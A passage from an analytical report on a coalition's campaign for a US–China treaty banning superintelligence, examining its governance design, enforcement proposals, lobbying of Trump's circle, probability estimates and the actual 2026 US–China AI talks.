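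His 2025 warning about compliance also needs an answer. Scher and colleagues, who likewise want the United States and China to lead, expect most countries to follow once they understand the danger. They would offer the others security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that still refused. This might well work, but joining under the threat of sanctions would give a country no more say over the rules.

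The coalition still treats the method as unsettled. In March 2026 it asked, in the draft programme for a symposium in Rome, *The ASI Race*, whether anyone could design a treaty-making process that both the United States and China would sign. It also asked whether a deal could secure American economic leadership and "contain China", and imagined a process led by Washington and backed by the Vatican's moral authority. China is unlikely to co-lead a treaty on those terms.

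### Could the organisation become a tyranny?

An organisation that could ban AI research everywhere while owning the most capable AI might become more powerful than any government. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative accepted that it might create a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, but hoped it would be democratic and federal. The organisation would take only powers that states, communities and individuals could not reliably exercise, and constitutional checks and periodic conventions would restrain it.

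In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi (2024) conceded that the Baruch Plan had lacked checks and balances and an elected world parliament. The AI version would therefore need safeguards that the original did not have. He and Savio also conceded that concentrated wealth and new media had distorted American democracy despite its admired constitution. They thought constitution-writing had improved greatly since 1787, and suggested citizens' assemblies, regular revision of the charter and digital tools to make decisions more open.

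These safeguards would help against slow decay, but they are less convincing against a sudden seizure of power. The organisation might alone control one or a few "root" AGIs more capable than any others. It would also decide what counted as safe, police everyone else's compliance, compete with private companies through its Lab and sell compliance certificates. Dividing this work among three agencies protects outsiders only if an independent court or assembly can overrule all of them, and the 2024 outline did not describe one.

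Guerreschi now claims that such a treaty would likely or very likely prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism, because of the treaty's dynamics and deliberate choices about how to negotiate it. This argument depends heavily on how the treaty is negotiated, so the move from an open assembly to talks between two leaders weakens it.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, because governments would monitor chips and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. This argument also supports the coalition's plan, if one accepts that somebody will otherwise build and control a superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues would stop the race without creating a shared frontier laboratory, which avoids one of the most dangerous concentrations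 of power in the coalition's design.

### Could anyone enforce the ban?

The R Street Institute is an American think tank that favours limited government. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that signed bans tend to reward whoever breaks them. One of its examples is the Soviet Union, which began a secret biological weapons programme immediately after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons. That convention had no system of inspection, so the example is an argument for verification.

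The 2024 outline gives little detail on how verification would work. It makes the AI Safety Agency responsible for it and the IT Security Agency responsible for trustworthy equipment, but sets no limit on the size of training runs and describes no inspections of data centres. The coalition says that pages 124 to 136 of its roughly 356-page Strategic Memo on how to win Trump's support cover treaty-making and the enforcement mechanisms that would prevent both superintelligence and authoritarianism. The summaries of the memo do not name these mechanisms.

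Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and requiring approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train.

To enforce the limits, governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using company reports, intelligence, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access there. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about two years to reach the upper limit, but only about a week to reach the lower one.

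Limits on computing power alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run at the lower limit could match what a run at the upper limit can produce now. They would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and would check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It is the most intrusive part of their plan, and they say they dislike it. The coalition's ban on dangerous research would need similar checks.

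Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, and warned that delay would make it less so. They also admit that a country could break the agreement openly. The R Street Institute gives the example of Japan, which left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s in 1934, after other countries had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. If AI chips still existed, a country that withdrew could quickly start a forbidden training run. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more of warning, but Scher and colleagues reject this because they want to keep today's AI in use. The coalition's Lab would increase the danger, because any member that seized its facilities would start from the most advanced AI in the world.

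The TCA's years of work on secure computing could be useful here. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that inspectors could allow more harmless uses with fewer visits, but they consider the technology immature. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to trust such a device, even if the other side had helped to make it. The TCA intended its certification body to solve this problem, but the body has yet to certify anything.

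## Whom has the coalition tried to persuade, and what has come of it?

Guerreschi has appealed publicly to an AI company, governments, experts and President Trump. Experts have been by far the most willing to help. Since 2025 the coalition has worked mostly in private, so its own progress reports are nearly the only evidence of whom it has reached.

### From OpenAI to the small states

The first appeal went to OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the month the company's board dismissed and then reinstated him. Altman had earlier spoken in favour of a global assembly like the US Constitutional Convention, and had said that people should not trust OpenAI unless it eventually shared its power with all of humanity. In *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI*, Guerreschi (2023) said he was taking Altman at his word and asked OpenAI to move all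 its core research into an international consortium under democratic control.

Guerreschi expected OpenAI's share of the consortium's revenue to raise the company's market value substantially. But that revenue depended on member states committing in advance to buy licences, and the consortium had no member states. Guerreschi has not reported a reply from Altman.

He had more hope of persuading governments. In March 2024 the Trustless Computing Association's *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* claimed that the association was close to gathering five to seven states from different parts of the world, and that dozens more would then be relatively easy to attract. The states were to meet in Geneva on 12 and 13 June. A month later Guerreschi (2024), in *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger*, admitted that only one small state,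 which he did not name, had agreed to take part, and asked how there could be a summit without states. Six other states and three of the five leading American AI companies had shown some interest but would not come.

On 23 April the Trustless Computing Association nevertheless published an open call for a "critical mass" of states to begin writing a treaty. It argued that nearly all leaders already understood how powerless they were over AI, and that they lacked a good treaty-making process rather than political will. But the association had already offered such a process to seven interested states and six had declined, which suggests otherwise. Forty people signed the call, including Jan Philipp Albrecht, a former German state minister, and Kay Firth-Butterfield, a former head of AI at the World Economic Forum, but no state did.

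The association moved the Geneva summit to November and held a smaller "pre-summit" on 12 June, online and in southern Italy, the day before the G7 summit began nearby. The Millennium Project announced the event in its own *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024) because its director was to speak there. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit was held along the G7 Summit in Italy* lists eleven speakers, including Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Patrick Roberts of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The only serving ambassador among them was Muhammadou Kah of The Gambia, who was also one of the association's advisers.

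When Guerreschi announced the coalition in July 2024, he planned to recruit NGOs first and then states. By the end of the year, the coalition was describing the Geneva meeting as a first summit, to be held in spring 2025. Its later progress reports do not mention a summit, so it almost certainly never took place.

The coalition's next open call, launched on 18 December 2024, invited researchers, policymakers and concerned citizens to join. In a post about it six weeks later, Guerreschi also made a case to each superpower's leader, arguing that Trump would make America and himself greater, that Xi would advance China's prosperity and "social harmony", and that both would go down as the greatest statesmen in history. The post drew no comments. The coalition had planned to approach both men directly but has reported no letter to Xi. It claims only that some of its contacts can reach "Beijing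 diplomatic channels".

### A dozen people around Trump

Guerreschi explained the new strategy in a fundraising appeal in late summer 2025. He thought that UN negotiations were too slow, that companies would break voluntary promises in a race, and that national laws would push development abroad. In his view, only the United States and China together could stop the race. Xi had been calling for global AI governance since 2023, so Guerreschi expected him to follow if Trump led. Guerreschi therefore saw Trump as the obstacle, and thought three or four of the people Trump listens to might persuade him if they acted together.

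Xi's part is harder than this reasoning suggests, because a leader can favour global governance in general and still refuse a ban on superintelligence or foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. But Guerreschi had good reason to give up on recruiting small states first, since he had persuaded only one in a year.

The coalition's main tool is its Strategic Memo. The 30 December 2025 version has profiles of at least 14 "influencers", the coalition's word for people who might sway Trump's AI policy. They include Vice President J.D. Vance, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the investor Peter Thiel, Altman, Elon Musk and Pope Leo XIV. Each profile covers the person's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and suggests ways to persuade them. Other chapters describe how enough of these people might come to agree.

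The coalition concludes from this research that most of them share humanist values with a religious or spiritual side and are privately uneasy about an unrestrained race. The profiles rest on articles and videos, which are weak evidence of what anyone thinks in private. Unease also hasn't stopped Musk or Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, from competing. The coalition could fairly answer that no company can stop alone, which is why company leaders might welcome a treaty.

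Guerreschi has variously said that the memo is based on more than 517 articles and videos, on more than 667 sources, and once on more than 667 sources for each person. Version 3.0 was due in January 2026, then in February, but was still a draft in the autumn.

### The tour, the letters and the roundtable

In October 2025 the coalition made its case in San Francisco and Washington. It reports making more than 85 contacts, compared with the 15 to 20 it had expected, at a cost of about $180 per "high-value meeting". Guerreschi went to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and gave staff letters for the companies' leaders. The coalition has not reported a reply from any of the leaders.

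The coalition's counts of the tour differ. One update lists 23 AI company officials and another lists "26+ meetings" with company staff, which could both be true if some people met Guerreschi more than once. One account lists 18 national security "engagements", while another lists eight national security contacts and four intelligence officials. Guerreschi has also described the 85 contacts as 85 meetings. A contact might be a long conversation with a senior adviser or a few words at a reception, and the coalition doesn't say how many were of each kind.

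The coalition had bigger plans for 2026. A second tour would cover Washington, Rome and the area around Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, before Trump and Xi met in the spring. It aimed for more than 150 meetings that year with people who could make introductions, more than 30 with influencers or their senior staff, and five to eight with influencers themselves. The coalition said it needed $100,000 to $400,000 for this, but did not report raising the money. Its later updates mention neither a second tour nor a meeting with any influencer.

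On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, the coalition published an open letter telling him that he could strike the AI "deal of the century". It says it also "routed" the letter, presumably through intermediaries, but reports no answer. Around the same time, it published an analysis of a possible alliance between the Vatican and Anthropic, after the Pope presented an encyclical on AI alongside one of the company's founders.

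The Vatican was also central to a symposium the coalition planned for 18 June at Palazzo Falletti in Rome. Participants were to discuss whether religious institutions should have a formal role in writing an AI treaty, in addition to a moral voice. The draft programme of March 2026 still had no confirmed partner, and it scheduled the follow-up sessions for 4 and 5 June, before the symposium itself. The coalition's later updates don't mention the symposium, and it probably did not happen.

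The coalition says the Washington roundtable took place in September. The organisers had hoped to attract officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office, but have not published who came. The coalition then replaced the planned series of roundtables with private "Consultations" on what a treaty led by the United States and China should contain, citing what it had learned at the first roundtable.

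In about October 2026 the coalition claimed "working channels" to four of the twelve "power brokers" it had identified. In early 2026 it had claimed "direct introducer pathways" to two of ten. That may be progress, but the coalition has not named the four or defined a working channel, which could be as little as email contact with an assistant. Even a channel to the right person would show only access, and the coalition has not reported that anyone on its list has raised its treaty with Trump.

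### A one-in-fifty chance of saving the world

In his 2025 appeal, Guerreschi gave the campaign a 5 to 15 per cent chance of influencing Trump, "with proper execution", and gave Trump a 10 to 30 per cent chance of then succeeding. He put the combined chance at 1 to 3 per cent. That range is centred correctly on 2 per cent, the product of the two midpoints, but it is narrower than his assumptions imply. Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.5 per cent, and multiplying the two high ones gives 4.5 per cent.

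He offered little support for the inputs. For the first, he cited Trump's liking for historic deals, the coalition's contacts and a planned trip to China. These are reasons to think influencing Trump is possible, but they don't show whether the chance is 10 per cent or one in a thousand. The estimate also assumed a budget of $100,000 to $500,000, well above what the coalition has reported raising since.

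The second input has to cover everything after Trump agrees. Xi must accept, negotiators must produce a text that really bans superintelligence, the US Senate must ratify it, inspections must work, and other countries must comply. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all five would be about 17 per cent. That is within Guerreschi's range, but 70 per cent is generous for several steps. At 40 per cent each, the chance of all five falls to about 1 per cent.

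Guerreschi then called his campaign's expected value "essentially infinite", because success would prevent extinction. By that reasoning, any action with any chance of preventing extinction would also be infinitely valuable, including the rival approaches he was arguing against. He gave those a 0.1 per cent chance and an expected value "near zero". A few lines later he wrote that the campaign would beat almost any alternative even at 0.1 per cent.

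His argument would be stronger if he assigned a finite value to preventing extinction. He put the cost of traditional advocacy at $10 million to $100 million, so his campaign would be 20 to 1,000 times cheaper for the same odds of success. The comparison would then depend on whether the odds really are equal. The calculation would also have to subtract the chance that a treaty would happen without the coalition, and the chance that a clumsy campaign would make one less likely.

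### Where the 77 per cent comes from

Guerreschi regularly says that 77 per cent of American voters support a "strong" international AI treaty. He does not name the poll this figure comes from in his 2025 or 2026 appeals. The most likely sources are two surveys by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland.

The earlier survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024), covered 3,610 registered voters. According to the Program for Public Consultation, these voters favoured an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects and a treaty banning weapons controlled by AI. The agency is fairly close to what the coalition wants. A 77 per cent figure from the later survey, of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, fits less well. In the Program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it is the share of Democrats who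 wanted the United States to work for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 75 per cent of Republicans.

Neither survey, as the programme describes it, asked about a treaty to ban superintelligence. The programme also briefs respondents and shows them arguments on both sides before they answer. Its results are a good guide to what people might think after reflection, but they do not show that three-quarters of voters already want such a treaty, or that Trump would lose votes by ignoring it.

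### Would Trump listen, and would he listen to them?

One reader of Guerreschi's 2026 appeal objected online that Trump would keep rejecting treaties, as he had before, and that the AI companies could always outbid a small charity for his attention. Guerreschi had argued that low approval ratings gave Trump a reason to seek a dramatic achievement. The reader compared this to expecting a gambler to start betting well because he is deep in debt, and suggested working to remove Trump from office.

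Guerreschi replied that removal was very unlikely and would only make Vance president, which would suit the coalition's plan even better. He thought Trump's weak ratings would make him more open to advisers he trusted, and referred the reader to a list of 22 reasons why Trump might agree. He is right about the practical point, since anyone who wants a treaty before 2029 has to deal with the president in office, but listing possible motives does not rebut an argument based on past behaviour.

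The other reader liked the idea and planned to donate, but worried that the team was "odd and not-well-connected". Guerreschi answered that he had grown up among the very wealthy in Italy, had come second in a national golf championship and had spent years in Miami Beach. He also cited the October tour and his contacts at the Vatican. His answer has some force, because personal introductions matter a great deal around Trump. However, he also said that the coalition needed only two influencers, such as Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to win over the rest, and neither is an obvious person to gain Trump's confidence.

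### Was anyone else trying?

In 2025 Guerreschi claimed that "zero organizations" were targeting Trump's inner circle on AI. By 2026 Guerreschi had softened this to "almost no one" doing the political work for an international treaty. Several people had by then made a similar case to the same audience, some before him:

- In April 2025 Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged Trump to secure his legacy as a peacemaker with an AI deal with China.
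- In July 2025 the researcher Jason Hausenloy used almost the coalition's own slogan in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). He wanted the two countries to compete on ordinary AI but agree to prevent superintelligence, with the threat of cyberattacks on data centres that broke the deal.
- In May 2026 Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a former Pentagon AI official, wrote Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* after meeting Chinese Communist Party advisers. He wanted narrow cooperation on weaponised and runaway AI, and tighter export controls at the same time.
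- The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* called for workable agreements with China by September 2026. Former Trump officials founded this think tank.

According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Chinese and Western groups had held a dozen unofficial discussions on AI since 2023.

The coalition can still claim a more specific niche, since most of these writers wanted less than a binding treaty with a new world body, and none describes a campaign built on profiles of Trump's confidants. But Beall and the America First Policy Institute have the standing in Trump's circle that the coalition is still trying to acquire, so they may be better placed to persuade him. They are also asking for something he is more likely to accept.

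### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that China would not be having the discussion if it were ahead. China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue, which was welcomed in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* as the end of a two-year freeze.

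After the leaders met again in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When the leaders talked in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement included this agreement.

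These steps go further than one would expect from the gambler comparison, but they fall far short of the coalition's treaty. They create no international body and set no limit on training. The protocol Bessent described in May is meant to restrain third parties, whereas the coalition wants the two governments to restrain themselves. Bessent rejected that idea on 8 September, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not.

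No public evidence links the talks to the coalition, which does not claim a part in them in its progress reports. Private persuasion can leave little evidence, but a group looking for donors would have good reason to mention a success. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say they think the turning point was instead Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and was too dangerous to release publicly.

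Writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander also argue against seeking a treaty now. They want technical experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its precautions conditional on the other's. Their example is the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a policy each country already thought wise for its own reasons. Limits on releasing models might come later, once the exchange has built trust. They warn that even modest talks can fail. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade disputes.

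Their approach is much easier to start than the coalition's, and it would train officials whom any later treaty would need. But it may be too slow if superintelligence is as close as the coalition fears. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one to two years and does not expect it to end in a single arms-control treaty.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. It did not expect a treaty from the September talks, but it wanted the two governments to start discussing how to slow the most advanced AI. It proposed an emergency "AI red phone", a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint presidential statement. The incident channel announced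 that September resembles the proposed red phone.
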